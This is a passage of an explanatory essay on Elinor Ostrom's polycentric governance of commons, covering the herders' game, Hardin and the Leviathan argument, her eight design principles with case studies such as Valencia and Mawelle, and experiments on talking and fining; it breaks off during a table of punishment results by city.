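# Polycentric governance of commons as an alternative to a global Leviathan

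## What is a commons problem, and why was central power thought to be the only cure?

A commons problem arises when many people draw on the same resource, or depend on the same shared benefit, and each gains by taking a little more or contributing a little less than would be best for the group. Overfished seas and overgrazed pastures are the standard examples. In the 1960s and 1970s, several influential writers concluded that only an outside power could stop such people from ruining what they shared. The American political economist Elinor Ostrom (1933–2012) disagreed. She studied fishers, farmers and herders who had governed a shared resource themselves over long periods, and won the 2009 Nobel prize in economics for that work. She also applied her argument to climate change, where the outside power would have to be a world government. The question of whether an outside power is necessary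 now arises for advanced artificial intelligence, which companies in several countries are developing with no common authority above them.

### Common-pool resources and public goods

Economists classify goods by exclusion, meaning how difficult it is to keep people from using a good, and subtractability, meaning whether one person's use leaves less for others. A loaf of bread is an ordinary private good because it is easy to guard and only one person can eat it. A common-pool resource is also subtractable, but keeping users out is difficult. A fishery is one example, since patrolling open water is expensive and a fish caught by one boat is lost to the others. Nobody can be kept from using a public good, and one person's use does not reduce it. *The Drama of the Commons* gives public radio, scientific knowledge and world peace as examples.

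The atmosphere belongs to both categories, depending on what people get from it. As a place to release greenhouse gases, it is a common-pool resource, because its capacity to absorb them safely is limited and each tonne emitted uses some of it. Dietz and colleagues list it beside fisheries and forests. A stable climate is a public good. Ostrom (2009) points out in *A Polycentric Approach for Coping with Climate Change* that everyone benefits from lower emissions, whether or not they helped pay for them.

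Overuse destroys a common-pool resource, whereas a public good is undersupplied because too few people pay for it. Both problems come from free riding, which means enjoying a shared benefit without contributing to it. A radio listener can enjoy a programme without donating to the station, and in a large audience one donation makes no noticeable difference. Similarly, fishers who observe a catch limit leave more fish for the one who ignores it.

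### Why each herder overgrazes

*Governing the Commons* (Ostrom, 1990) sets out the problem as a game between two herders who share a meadow. The meadow can feed a fixed number of animals for a season. A herder who restrains himself grazes half that number, while one who overgrazes puts out as many animals as he can sell at a profit. The table gives one herder's profit for each combination of choices, and the other herder faces the same figures.

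| | The other restrains himself | The other overgrazes |
|---|---|---|
| **He restrains himself** | 10 | −1 |
| **He overgrazes** | 11 | 0 |

If the other herder restrains himself, overgrazing earns 11 instead of 10. If the other overgrazes, overgrazing earns 0 instead of −1. Overgrazing is better by one unit in either case, so the herder does not need to guess what his neighbour will do. Game theorists call such a choice a dominant strategy. Both herders therefore overgraze and earn nothing, although each would have earned 10 if both had shown restraint, and neither can improve his position by changing course alone. Promising restraint beforehand does not help, since a herder still gains one unit by breaking his promise.

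This is the structure of the prisoner's dilemma, named after a story about two arrested accomplices. Each gets a lighter sentence by informing on the other, whatever the other does, so both inform and serve longer than if both had kept silent.

Economists had reached a similar result for fisheries in the 1950s. In the model of H. Scott Gordon and M. B. Schaefer, which Dietz and colleagues describe, the total catch rises with fishing effort up to a maximum sustainable yield, then declines because the remaining stock cannot replace itself fast enough. Profit for the fishery as a whole peaks at a lower level of effort. Where anyone may fish, effort goes past both points because each fisher counts the cost of his own boat but ignores the losses he causes everyone else by thinning the stock.

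### Hardin, Olson and the call for Leviathan

The ecologist Garrett Hardin gave the problem its popular name in "The Tragedy of the Commons", a 1968 article in *Science*. He imagined a pasture open to all. A herder who adds one more animal receives the whole benefit but bears only a fraction of the damage from overgrazing, so every herder keeps adding animals until the pasture fails. Hardin used the pasture to illustrate his main subject, population growth. He did not think appeals to conscience would help, because people who hold back lose out to those who don't and disappear over time. His remedy was "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon", meaning rules that people consent to and that are then imposed on them by force. He did not specify in that phrase who would do the coercing, but according to Dietz and colleagues, readers usually inferred that it had to be the state.

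Three years earlier, in *The Logic of Collective Action*, the economist Mancur Olson had argued more generally that people with a shared interest will not necessarily act together to further it, as political theorists commonly assumed. A person who will receive the benefit anyway has little reason to contribute, so rational, self-interested people will not act on their common interest unless the group is small or something such as coercion changes their incentives. The theory is less bleak than many who cite it suggest. Ostrom notes that Olson left open the case of middle-sized groups, and that he defined group size by how noticeable each member's actions are, not by the number of members.

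Both arguments rest on a premise of the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who published *Leviathan* in 1651. Hobbes argued that without a common power over them, people cannot rely on one another's promises, and even those who want peace must prepare for conflict. In his view, they can escape this condition only by submitting to a sovereign, which he called Leviathan, strong enough to force everyone to keep agreements.

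In the 1970s several writers applied the premise to the environment. The political scientist William Ophuls, quoted by Ostrom, wrote in 1973 that cooperation could not solve environmental problems and that humanity would avoid the tragedy only through "the tragic necessity of Leviathan". The economist Robert Heilbroner thought in 1974 that "iron governments", perhaps military ones, would be necessary. Hardin also used Hobbes's term in 1978, arguing that in a crowded world people must answer to a coercive force outside themselves. Others favored milder measures, such as regulation by public agencies or international authorities, but they also wanted a body above the users to have control.

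A rival school recommended private property. If each herder owned half the meadow, he would bear the full cost of overgrazing it. This remedy also depends on an authority, because somebody has to assign the shares, and it fits some resources badly. The mathematician Colin Clark, whom Ostrom cites, considered individual property rights in marine fish stocks virtually out of the question. Both schools assumed that the cure had to come from outside and be imposed on the users, and Ostrom attacked that assumption.

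### What the central authority has to know

The herders' game can be used to make the case for central power. Suppose an authority fines herders 2 units for overgrazing. If a herder's neighbour shows restraint, overgrazing now earns the herder 9 instead of 11, less than the 10 from restraint. If the neighbour overgrazes, overgrazing earns the herder −2, while restraint earns −1. Restraint is now the better choice whatever the neighbour does, so both herders choose it and earn 10 each.

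That result requires an authority which knows how many animals the meadow can carry, detects every violation, never fines the innocent and costs nothing to run. Ostrom shows what happens when the authority knows the meadow but makes mistakes about the herders. Let the authority judge each herder correctly 70 per cent of the time, so that it fines 70 per cent of overgrazers and, by mistake, 30 per cent of those who held back. The average payoffs become:

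| One herder's average profit | No authority | Authority that never errs | Authority right 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain themselves | 10 | 10 | 9.4 |
| He restrains himself, the other overgrazes | −1 | −1 | −1.6 |
| He overgrazes, the other restrains himself | 11 | 9 | 9.6 |
| Both overgraze | 0 | −2 | −1.4 |

Overgrazing is again the better choice whatever the neighbour does, so both herders overgraze and end up with −1.4 each, which is worse than they would do without the authority. (Ostrom's text prints −1.6 here, but her own formula gives −1.4.) If the authority is right with probability *p*, an overgrazer loses 2*p* in fines on average and a restrained herder loses 2(1 − *p*). Restraint is the better choice only if the difference, 4*p* − 2, exceeds the one unit that overgrazing gains, so *p* must be above 0.75.

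In the game, heavier fines can make up for an authority's poor information. With a fine of 10, an authority that is right 60 per cent of the time is accurate enough to make both herders hold back. But each herder then loses an average of 4 units a season to mistaken fines, and the game leaves out the cost of running the authority.

The historical record suggests that the problem of information arises in practice. In the 1960s and 1970s many governments, particularly in developing countries, took forests, pastures and inshore fisheries into state ownership. Dietz and colleagues report that some of these transfers were disastrous for the resources they were meant to protect. Typically the new laws made it illegal for local people to go on managing the resource, while the state lacked the means to monitor the boundaries or the harvest. The managed commons became open to anyone, and users raced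 to take what they could. These weaknesses count against the view that state ownership is a dependable cure.

### The assumptions behind the prediction

Ostrom, in her climate paper, lists four assumptions that most game-theoretic models of such dilemmas share:

1. Everyone knows the full structure of the situation and all the payoffs, and nobody inside the situation can alter them.
2. Everyone decides independently and at the same time.
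3. The participants do not communicate.
4. No central authority is present to enforce agreements among them.

If the participants meet only once, or a known and limited number of times, these assumptions imply that no one will cooperate. The logic is sound, and the dispute is about how often real situations meet the assumptions.

The prisoner's dilemma assumes that payoffs are fixed. The prisoners cannot change the choices the prosecutor offers them because they are in jail, but herders can meet and change the rules of the meadow. Ostrom thought that policy writers had mistaken an analytical simplification for a fact about the people concerned.

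Two herders can also sustain cooperation if they expect to share the meadow for years, because each can respond to what the other did last season. Suppose each restrains himself until the other overgrazes, then overgrazes every season after that. A herder who breaks this arrangement gains one unit now but loses 10 in every later season, so restraint is worthwhile even if the chance of another season together is only one in eleven. Repetition doesn't guarantee cooperation, however, because mutual overgrazing is also a stable outcome.

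In the experiments summarised in Ostrom's Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States* (2009), simply letting participants talk reduced overharvesting and raised their joint earnings, although the standard theory predicts that talk changes nothing when promises are not binding. Reviewing wider field and laboratory research in the climate paper, Ostrom reports plenty of free riding but also a surprisingly large number of people who cooperate. People tend to cooperate when they have reliable information, care about the long term and their reputation, and can check that most others are complying. Laws depend on some of the same conditions, since enforcement costs far less when citizens think a rule is fair and believe that others obey it.

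Finally, enforcement need not come from a ruler. In another version of the herders' game, Ostrom lets the two negotiate a contract before the season starts. They agree to each graze half the permitted number of animals and to split the cost of an enforcer. Each earns 10 minus his share of that cost, so the contract is worth signing as long as the share is below 10. Either can refuse to sign, so neither can end up with less than 0. The herders also know the meadow and see each other's animals every day, which a distant official does not. Ostrom did not present this as a cure for everything, since the herders may misjudge the meadow, their monitoring may break down, or the enforcer may fail to act. The model still assumes an outside party who reliably upholds the contract, but the herders choose that party and write the rules.

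Critics objected that Hardin had confused common property with open access. Common property has known owners and rules about who may use it and how, while open access, as in Hardin's pasture, has neither. Hardin later accepted part of this criticism. In a revised statement published by The Garrett Hardin Society, he wrote that under conditions of overpopulation, freedom in an *unmanaged* commons brings ruin.

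### The world has no sovereign

The argument for central power looks strongest when the commons is the whole planet, and Ostrom acknowledged that on the surface it seems to fit climate change precisely. Millions of people decide how to travel, heat their homes and invest without consulting others whose decisions matter just as much, and no global body makes binding decisions about energy use. Olson's exception for small groups offers little help here, and neither does dividing up the air. The herders' contract is also harder to copy, because two herders can appeal to a court or an arbitrator whose rulings the state will uphold, while sovereign states have no equivalent above them. A reader who accepts the case for a Leviathan to manage a pasture will therefore readily conclude that the atmosphere needs a world government.

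Ostrom's first reply was that if the theory predicts badly for pastures and fisheries, where researchers can test it, there is reason to doubt it as the sole guide to global problems. This weakens the case for a global Leviathan but does not refute it, since success among a few hundred villagers may tell us little about billions of strangers, and Ostrom said that solutions are much easier to craft on a small scale. Her second reply was that a single global solution also runs into free riding, because states have to agree to it and each has reason to let the others carry the burden. When she wrote in 2009, more than 180 countries had ratified the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on greenhouse gas emissions, but the United States had not. A world sovereign could make states comply, but if states free ride without one, as the theory predicts, it is hard to see how they would ever create it.

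Ostrom's alternative to both world government and unregulated competition was polycentric governance, in which many centres of decision act independently, overlap, and adjust to one another under some general rules. The idea came from the study of cities. In 1961 her husband Vincent Ostrom, with Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren, defended the patchwork of local governments in American metropolitan areas against critics who saw only chaos in it. On a planetary scale the centres would include towns, provinces, national governments, regional blocs and international bodies, each making rules within its own sphere and learning from what the others try, with none ruling all the rest. Ostrom did not deny that global policies were needed, but she objected to relying on them alone or waiting for them. Her evidence that people can govern themselves this way comes mostly from small commons that lasted,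 from which she drew eight design principles. American cities adjust to one another under general rules supplied by state and federal law, but no comparable law exists above sovereign states, so in a planetary system the centres would have to uphold the general rules among themselves.

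## What did Ostrom find in commons that lasted?

Ostrom drew her eight design principles from case studies that other researchers had written. In the mid-1980s she and her colleagues at Indiana University found that anthropologists, historians, foresters and rural sociologists had described many shared fisheries, pastures, forests and irrigation systems, but rarely cited work from outside their own discipline or region. The group's bibliography grew from nearly 1,000 cases to almost 5,000 by 1989. The group selected a much smaller number for close study. A case qualified only if its author had done extended fieldwork and reported the resource's physical structure, the users' behavior, the rules they followed and the results.

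### How Ostrom chose and compared the cases

*Governing the Commons* examines a still smaller set. The long-lasting cases are the Swiss village of Törbel, three mountain villages in Japan, four irrigated districts in eastern Spain, and a group of irrigation associations in the Philippines. The youngest of these institutions was more than 100 years old when Ostrom wrote, and the oldest more than 1,000. Besides age, she required that the resource had remained productive and that the users had changed their rules over time through their own procedures. She did not claim that any of the arrangements was the best possible.

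Ostrom compared these cases with failures and near-failures, including two Turkish fisheries, groundwater basins in California's Mojave Desert, and a fishery and several irrigation projects in Sri Lanka. She also studied three groundwater basins near Los Angeles, where users had created new institutions recently enough for her to trace how they did it.

Ostrom found no specific rule that all the lasting cases shared. In the Japanese villages, rights to the commons belonged to households, in most of the Spanish districts they went with the land, and in the Philippines they belonged to holders of shares in an association. She therefore looked for more general conditions that these different rules satisfied. Seven conditions were met in every lasting case, and an eighth was met in the larger ones. Neither of the Turkish fisheries met any of the eight, and one of the Sri Lankan irrigation projects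 met only the first, clear boundaries.

The lasting cases cannot test the principles, because Ostrom derived the principles from them. She also chose those cases because they had endured, so they cannot show how often self-government works. If a hundred villages had adopted all eight principles and ninety had collapsed centuries ago, the ten survivors would look the same today. The failed commons she also studied reduce this problem somewhat, but there were only a few of them. Ostrom called the list speculative and declined to say that the principles were necessary for success.

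### The irrigation communities of Valencia

Valencia, on the east coast of Spain, gets about 10 inches of rain a year, and its farmers depend on canals from the Turia River. Most of their farms are smaller than a hectare. On 29 May 1435, 84 farmers who shared two of the canals met in a monastery to approve written rules. The rules covered who had a right to water, how the farmers would divide it in good years and bad, who would maintain the canals, and what fines rule-breakers would pay. Some of these customs were older than the Christian reconquest of the city in 1238.

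The right to water belongs to the land, and each irrigated plot is entitled to a share in proportion to its size. In the rare years of abundance, farmers take what they want. In an ordinary dry season, the water passes from farm to farm in a fixed order, from the head of the canal to its tail. When his turn comes, a farmer opens his gate and takes as much as his crops need, provided he wastes none. If he is not ready, he waits for the next round. In a severe drought, canal officials decide how long each farmer may keep his gate open, giving priority to the crops in greatest need.

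A farmer who steals water in a dry season might save an entire crop. The rotation makes theft difficult because the next farmer in line is waiting at his own gate and will notice if his neighbour runs over time, and the neighbour's presence stops him from starting early. Paid guards also patrol the canals. They answer to an official called the syndic, whom the farmers elect and who must himself farm land on the canal. Every Thursday the syndics of seven canals sit as a water court outside the cathedral. They hear complaints in public and without lawyers, and the syndic of the canal in dispute takes no part in the decision. Afterwards they meet to settle matters that affect several canals, such as when to begin the low-water procedures.

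The historian Thomas Glick studied books of fines from Castellón, a similarly organised district. Guards and farmers reported 441 offences in 1443 and 499 in 1486, of which about 200 a year involved taking water illegally. Ostrom estimated that the district's roughly 1,000 irrigators each had about 25 chances a year to steal water, or 25,000 in total, so the recorded rate of theft was 0.8 per cent. The guards must have missed some thefts, but even if the true rate was four times as high, farmers obeyed the rules about 97 per cent of the time. The fines were usually no more than a few pennies.

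A commons can last for centuries without being efficient. Arthur Maass and Raymond Anderson compared the Spanish districts, leaving out the cost of water and administration, and found that Valencia's system made the least efficient use of farmers' other resources. The most efficient system was Alicante's, where farmers can buy and sell rights to water.

### The eight design principles

The numbering below follows Ostrom, with her wording simplified.

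1. *Clear boundaries.* Users know what they are managing and who may use it. Without this, outsiders can harvest whatever the users save by holding back. Under articles that the residents of Törbel signed in 1483, a stranger who bought land in the village gained no right to graze animals on the common mountain pasture or to fell timber. The existing rights-holders decided whether to admit him.

2. *Rules that fit the place, with benefits in proportion to contributions.* A uniform rule ignores the peculiarities of each resource, and people who do much of the work for little of the harvest have reason to stop working. A Törbel rule of 1517 forbids villagers to send more cows to the summer pasture than they can feed through the winter, which ties each family's grazing to what its farm can support. In a federation of nine irrigation associations in the Philippines, the three that supply 48 per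 cent of the labour and materials receive 55 per cent of the water.

3. *A say in the rules.* Most people who live under the rules can take part in changing them. They see the resource every day, so they are well placed to notice when a rule has stopped working. In the Philippine associations each share carries one vote, along with a plot in every section of the land, some near the head of the canal and some near the tail. When water runs short, members can quickly agree to leave the lowest section dry because all of them have land there.

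4. *Monitoring by the users or by people who answer to them.* Everybody benefits when someone watches for violations, so monitoring is itself open to free riding. The lasting commons made watching cheap, as in Valencia, or rewarded it. The official who enforced the winter-feeding rule in Törbel kept half of the fines.

5. *Graduated sanctions.* Penalties start small and rise with repeated or serious violations. A heavy fine for one lapse in a desperate season can turn a normally honest user against the rules. In the Japanese villages, a patrol that caught an occasional intruder might simply demand cash and sake. The village also kept the stolen harvest and held the intruder's tools and horse until he paid a fine, which could be very small or very large. For the worst offences it could ostracise or banish him. One patrolman in the village of Hirano came upon thirty people, some of them heads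 of leading households, cutting poles before the permitted date. They thought that the headman had set the date too late to save their vegetables. Their penalty was a donation to the village school.

6. *Cheap and quick ways to settle disputes.* Even a simple rule needs interpretation. If every irrigator must send one person for one day to clean the canals, someone has to decide whether a small child counts as a person and whether four hours count as a day. If nobody does, families will start sending their weakest members. Valencia has its Thursday court. In Murcia, farther south, the irrigators choose a new court by lot each month from among the canals' officials.

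7. *Recognition of the right to organise.* Outside governments do not overrule the users' institutions. If officials accept only their own rules, anyone who dislikes a local rule can go over the users' heads. Newfoundland's fisheries regulations wrote the fishing villages' own rules into law. Canadian federal officials later treated the entire east coast as a fishery without local rules, which put those village systems at risk.

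8. *Nested institutions.* In larger systems, small groups manage their own affairs inside bigger bodies that handle shared problems. The nine Philippine associations depend on a single dam, about 100 metres long, which they build from bamboo, banana leaves, sand and rock. The river destroys it every rainy season. A joint board decides when to rebuild, and each association sends materials and workers but runs its own land and finances. In 1980 the average working member owed about 39 days of unpaid labour and meetings, and turned up for 94 per cent of them.

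These rules protect insiders, who could be a narrow group. Törbel's communal rights passed to men who owned property in the village. Some Japanese villages gave political rights to almost every household, but others granted them more narrowly. A farmer in Alicante needed 1.8 hectares to vote in the irrigators' general assembly, although 63 per cent of the farms there were smaller than one hectare. It is hard to see how that assembly gave most users a say in the rules. Ostrom still counted Alicante among the cases that met the third principle, which leaves much to the judgment of whoever applies it.

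Ostrom, Burger and colleagues acknowledged in *Revisiting the Commons* (1999) that any method of exclusion affects who gains and who loses. It may shut out people who have cared for a resource for generations, and it may make latecomers pay heavily to join. Törbel also kept its numbers down through late marriage, celibacy and emigration, so preserving the pasture depended partly on some people never having a family or a livelihood there. We can't tell from this whether the pasture would have survived with more equal rights, but the durability of a commons is not evidence that it is fair. Ostrom also noted that users in her lasting cases did not differ greatly in wealth, skills or ethnicity, so these cases provide little evidence about communities with deep divisions.

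### A fishery that added too many nets

The fishers of Mawelle, a village at the southern tip of Sri Lanka, devised an elaborate system for sharing their beach but could not limit how many people used it. Ostrom took the case from the anthropologist Paul Alexander, who spent two years there. Most of the village's 300 or so fishers used beach seines, nets half a mile long that took at least eight men to haul in. A net cost about three times a household's annual income, so eight people usually owned one together, with one share each.

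The beach had room for two nets at a time. The site on the harbour side produced the biggest catches, and the first haul of the morning was usually the best. The fishers therefore rotated their nets in a fixed sequence, so that each in turn got the dawn haul on the harbour side and then the dawn haul at the other site. Alexander never saw a quarrel about whose turn it was, although violence was common in the village.

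This worked well with about 20 nets, but each family could gain by adding another. With 20 nets there were 160 shares. If a man left his single share to two sons, each would receive 1/320 of the year's catch. If one of them instead joined in building a twenty-first net, each son would hold one of 168 shares, nearly twice as much. Once the beach was fully used, that gain could only come out of the other families' catch.

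The village grew by 70 per cent in the three decades to 1931. A 1933 law limited the village to the nets already in use. Officials registered 32 nets but did not enforce the limit. A new road and a nearby ice factory then opened the market for fresh fish, and prices rose fourfold between 1938 and 1941. By 1945 there were 71 nets. In 1946 the fishers persuaded a government agent to set a limit of 77, and over the next two decades owners added only seven more.

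In 1964 an entrepreneur who wanted to enter the fishery turned to his member of parliament for help. A district official first refused to register more nets and then gave way. Within about a year two local factions had added 24 nets. The established owners twice kept them out by restarting the sequence just before the first new net's turn. At the third attempt rival crews fought at sea, and police stayed for weeks to make sure the new nets were included. By 1971 the village had about 100 nets, and the average net went out only seven times that year.

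Ostrom concluded that the fishers understood what was happening and could design good rules, but lacked the authority to keep newcomers out. Her conclusion fits the events of 1964 to 1966 well but the earlier years less well, because much of the early pressure came from the village's own families, and the only limit that held for a while was set by the government. Mawelle is better evidence that political interference can ruin a local system than that the fishers would have restrained themselves if left alone.

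The case also shows that good rules can work badly when conditions change rapidly. Most of the lasting commons had stable populations, and their users had generations to correct mistakes. Japan's population, for example, barely grew between 1721 and 1846. Ostrom and colleagues observed that when many new users arrive at once, they may not share the established users' understanding of the resource, and the established users may then give up their own restraint or join the race to use it. Even well-established commons can adjust slowly. As labour became more expensive in Switzerland, villages that needed unanimous consent to change their rules adapted more slowly than the others.

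### Communal, private and state management compared

Case histories such as Mawelle's cannot show what would have happened under different management, but comparisons between neighbouring places come a little closer. Ostrom and colleagues reported one by the anthropologist David Sneath, who used satellite images of the grasslands where southern Siberia, Mongolia and northern China meet. Mongolia had let herders keep their group rights to pasture and move their animals long distances between seasons. Russia and China had set up state-owned collectives with permanent settlements, and China had more recently divided pasture among individual households.

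| Section of the grassland | Management | Share of pasture degraded |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | State collectives, permanent settlement | About three-quarters |
| China | State collectives, then household allotments | More than one-third |
| Mongolia | Group property, seasonal movement | About one-tenth |

Here traditional group property did better than both standard remedies, state ownership and private division. But the Mongolian herds also moved, while the others largely stayed put, and constant grazing around a settlement can wear out the land whoever owns it. The figures do not separate the effect of ownership from that of herd movement, or account for differences in population, the number of animals or earlier farming. Three countries are too few to tell so many possible causes apart.

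The evidence from Nepal is stronger. The political scientist Wai Fung Lam compared cropping intensity in 97 farmer-run irrigation systems and 21 government-owned ones. An intensity of 100 per cent means that farmers fully use all the land for one season, and 300 per cent means they do so for three.

| Part of the system | Farmer-run | Government-owned |
|---|---|---|
| Near the head of the canal | 246% | 208% |
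| Near the tail | 237% | 182% |

The gap was larger at the tail, where farmers depend on those upstream to let water through. Government systems had dams and gates of concrete and steel, while farmers built theirs from mud, stones and trees. Lam used a statistical model to control for system size, slope, differences in farmers' incomes and other water sources. Both government ownership and modern dams were still associated with less water reaching the tail.

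Ostrom and colleagues also describe Chiregad, where the government replaced five systems run by farmers with a modern one. The designers concentrated on the engineering and did not study the farmers' rules for sharing water. The new system never reliably supplied more than two of the villages the old systems had served, and harvests were poorer than before. Because the land was the same, differences between places cannot explain the decline, although other changes over the same period might have contributed.

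Nobody assigned these pastures and canals to their managers at random. Governments may have built irrigation systems in the more difficult valleys, where farmers had not managed to build their own, and a statistical model can correct only for measured differences. The data also omit farmer-run systems that collapsed long ago. The Nepalese results therefore do not prove that farmers would run every canal better, but they are strong evidence against the assumption that outside experts with better materials will improve on local management.

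### Later tests of the principles

Twenty years after Ostrom's book appeared, Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, gathered 91 studies relevant to the eight principles and scored each from 1 (highly unsupportive) to 5 (highly supportive). When two coders disagreed, they used the lower score. The average was 3.73, a little short of "moderately supportive". Detailed case studies averaged 3.85 and the eight statistical studies 3.50. Nine mainly theoretical works averaged 2.33, so more of the criticism came from argument than from field data.

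The reviewers then coded 77 cases, recording whether each commons had succeeded over the long term and whether each principle was present. They split three of the principles into two parts each. The last column of the table shows how strongly each principle was associated with success, from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect match.

| Principle | Present in successes | Present in failures | Association |
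|---|---|---|---|
| 1a. Clear boundaries around users | 31 of 33 | 8 of 30 | 0.69 |
| 1b. Clear boundaries around the resource | 22 of 26 | 9 of 16 | 0.31 |
| 2a. Rules fit local conditions | 20 of 20 | 5 of 10 | 0.74 |
| 2b. Benefits match contributions | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 | 0.63 |
| 3. Users have a say in the rules | 20 of 26 | 7 of 23 | 0.47 |
| 4a. Monitors are present | 32 of 35 | 10 of 28 | 0.59 |
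| 4b. Monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 29 | 1 of 9 | 0.79 |
| 5. Graduated sanctions | 13 of 17 | 7 of 19 | 0.40 |
| 6. Cheap ways to settle disputes | 26 of 28 | 8 of 14 | 0.43 |
| 7. Recognition of the right to organise | 28 of 31 | 13 of 20 | 0.31 |
| 8. Nested institutions | 27 of 31 | 13 of 20 | 0.26 |

Every principle was more common among successes than failures, and for all but the eighth the difference was too large to be easily explained by chance. Who the monitors answer to matters a good deal. Among cases with enough information, 27 of 29 successes had monitors who were users or accountable to them, compared with one in nine failures. State recognition and nesting distinguished successes from failures less well because most of the failures had them too.

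This review answers the objection about surviving cases better than the 1990 book did, because failures made up nearly half of the cases for several principles. Coding remains a weakness. The studies gave usable information on any one principle in at most 63 of the 77 cases, and on one principle in only 22. The coders relied on what each study's author had written, so an author who admired a commons could easily have described both its rules and its results too favourably. The result does not seem to come from researchers looking for principles they already knew from Ostrom's list, because the 31 studies that never mentioned the principles were, if anything, slightly more supportive than the 60 that did.

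An association does not show which factor influences the other. Cox and colleagues cite a study of 95 community forests in India in which forests with a guard were in worse condition. The study suggests that villagers hired guards because their forests were already in trouble. Success could also help a commons meet other principles, because a commons that is doing well has more to spend on meetings and courts, and its members may find it easier to trust one another.

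Some critics think the principles describe communities as tidier than they are. Herding groups in the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, share overlapping pastures and negotiate access as conditions change, so a fixed boundary around land or people would hinder them. Most of these critics want more flexible boundaries, not open access. The table partly supports them, since a clear boundary around the resource mattered less than a clear idea of who its users were.

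The social scientist Frances Cleaver and others also argue that a few influential families or outside officials can make a village's decisions even when everybody may speak in its assembly. One of the studies in the review describes a Tanzanian village where all residents belonged to the assembly, but it was ineffective and the communal grazing land deteriorated. A coder who looks only for a formal right to take part would record the third principle as present there. This could skew the results in either direction, and only fieldwork can establish who actually decides.

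Cox and colleagues tested the principles one at a time because too much information was missing to test them together. In *Explaining Success and Failure in the Commons* (2016), Jacopo Baggio and colleagues looked for combinations of principles that recurred among successes in 69 cases from irrigation, fishing and forestry. The most useful principles depended on the resource. Clear rules about who belonged to the group mattered more where the resource moved, as fish do, and monitoring mattered more where it stayed in one place, as forests do. Rules that fitted local conditions and benefits that matched contributions were important in all three settings. Like the earlier review, this one relied on other people's case studies, which had many gaps. Its results suggest that users may do better by starting from the particular resource they share than by copying all eight principles from a list.

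## How can rules hold without a central enforcer?

Hobbes wrote that covenants, or agreements, without the sword are but words, yet the irrigators of Castellón mostly kept theirs under fines of a few pennies. Field cases can't show which difference made people comply, because a Spanish canal and a failed fishery differ in so many ways. In a laboratory, researchers can change one rule at a time, as Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) did in *Covenants with and without a Sword* with groups that shared an artificial commons. Some groups could talk, some could fine one another and some could do both, but no outsider enforced what they agreed.

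### Talking and fining in the laboratory

In each round, eight people at computer terminals each divided their tokens between two investments. One paid a fixed 5 cents per token, like a wage, regardless of what anyone else did. The other represented the commons and paid 23 − 0.25X cents per token, where X was the total number of tokens the group put into it. Each additional token therefore lowered the rate for everyone.

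The group does best with 36 tokens in the commons. Each token then pays 14 cents, 9 more than the wage, which gives the group a surplus of 324 cents. But any one player can still gain by adding tokens, because he keeps all they earn while the lower rate affects all eight players. The game is in a Nash equilibrium, where nobody can gain by changing only his own choice, when each player has 8 tokens in the commons, or 64 in all. Each token then pays 7 cents and the surplus is 128 cents, about 40 per cent of the maximum. Beyond 72 tokens, the commons pays less than the wage.

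Some groups received 10 tokens per person and others 25. The 10-token groups had 80 tokens in total and could invest barely enough to make the commons pay less than the wage. The 25-token groups had 200 and could do far more damage. The table shows the share of the greatest possible surplus that players reached. The figures come from Ostrom's *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* (1998), except for one from her Nobel lecture. A negative share means the players would have earned more by leaving the commons alone.

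| What the players could do | 10 tokens each | 25 tokens each | 25 tokens, after fees and fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither talk nor fine | 37% | −3% | – |
| Talk before every round | close to 100% | 62% | – |
| Fine one another, without talking | not run | 39% | gain wiped out |
| Talk once, then fine one another | not run | 85% | 69% |
| Agree on their own rules and fines | not run | 93% | 90% |

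Silent groups did about as badly as the theory predicts, or worse. In the groups that could talk, players completed ten silent rounds, then met face to face before each further round and returned to their terminals to choose in private. They learned only the group's total, so they could tell that somebody had cheated but not who. Even so, players in the 10-token groups broke their promises on only 19 of 368 occasions. In the 25-token groups, where cheating was more tempting, they did so 13 per cent of the time. Cheating infuriated the others, and a remark such as "some scumbucket is investing more than we agreed upon" was often enough to bring the unknown cheat back into line.

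With fining, players could now see what each person had invested, and could pay a fee of 5 to 20 cents to take between 10 and 80 cents from somebody else. They did pay, though a selfish player never should, since he alone bears the fee while everyone shares the benefit of a disciplined group. They fined more often when the fee was low and when the fine was large relative to it. But they fined so much that the costs used up what they had gained. A few fines went to people who had put little into the commons, apparently from players who had been fined and were guessing at who had done it.

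The highest returns came from groups that wrote their own rules. Six groups of experienced players met to decide how much each person should invest, whether to allow fines and how large to make them. Four reached an agreement, and their members broke it 4 per cent of the time. The two that did not agree achieved only 56 per cent of the possible surplus and had a defection rate of 42 per cent. Six groups is a small sample, and the groups were not randomly assigned to agree or not, so the four that agreed may have been more cooperative to begin with. However, *Communication trumps penalties in new study of social-ecological systems* (2010) describes a later experiment by Ostrom and others with a different design. Participants steered figures around a computerised landscape to collect tokens, and communication again did more than penalties.

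These results are hard to reconcile with Hobbes, since communication achieved a good deal even without fines, while fines alone achieved almost nothing. But the players were not in anything like Hobbes's state of nature. The experimenters set the payoffs, collected every fine and paid out the winnings, and no player could seize another's tokens or refuse to pay. The experiments show that a group can write its own rules and discipline its own members once somebody has secured these basic conditions.

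### When people punish the cooperators

The stray fines against restrained players were part of a wider pattern. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran the same experiment in 16 cities with a total of 1,120 university students, using a public good instead of a common-pool resource. Four anonymous players each received 20 tokens and chose how many to give to a joint project. Each token given paid 0.4 tokens to every player, so the group received 1.6 tokens while the giver lost 0.6. If all four gave everything, each ended with 32 tokens instead of 20.

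Each group played ten rounds in which players could only give or withhold tokens, and ten in which they could also punish each other after seeing what the others had given. A punisher spent one token to take three from another player. Players did not learn who had punished them. The table shows average contributions, out of 20 tokens, in seven of the cities.

| City | Without punishment | With punishment |
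|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Istanbul | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

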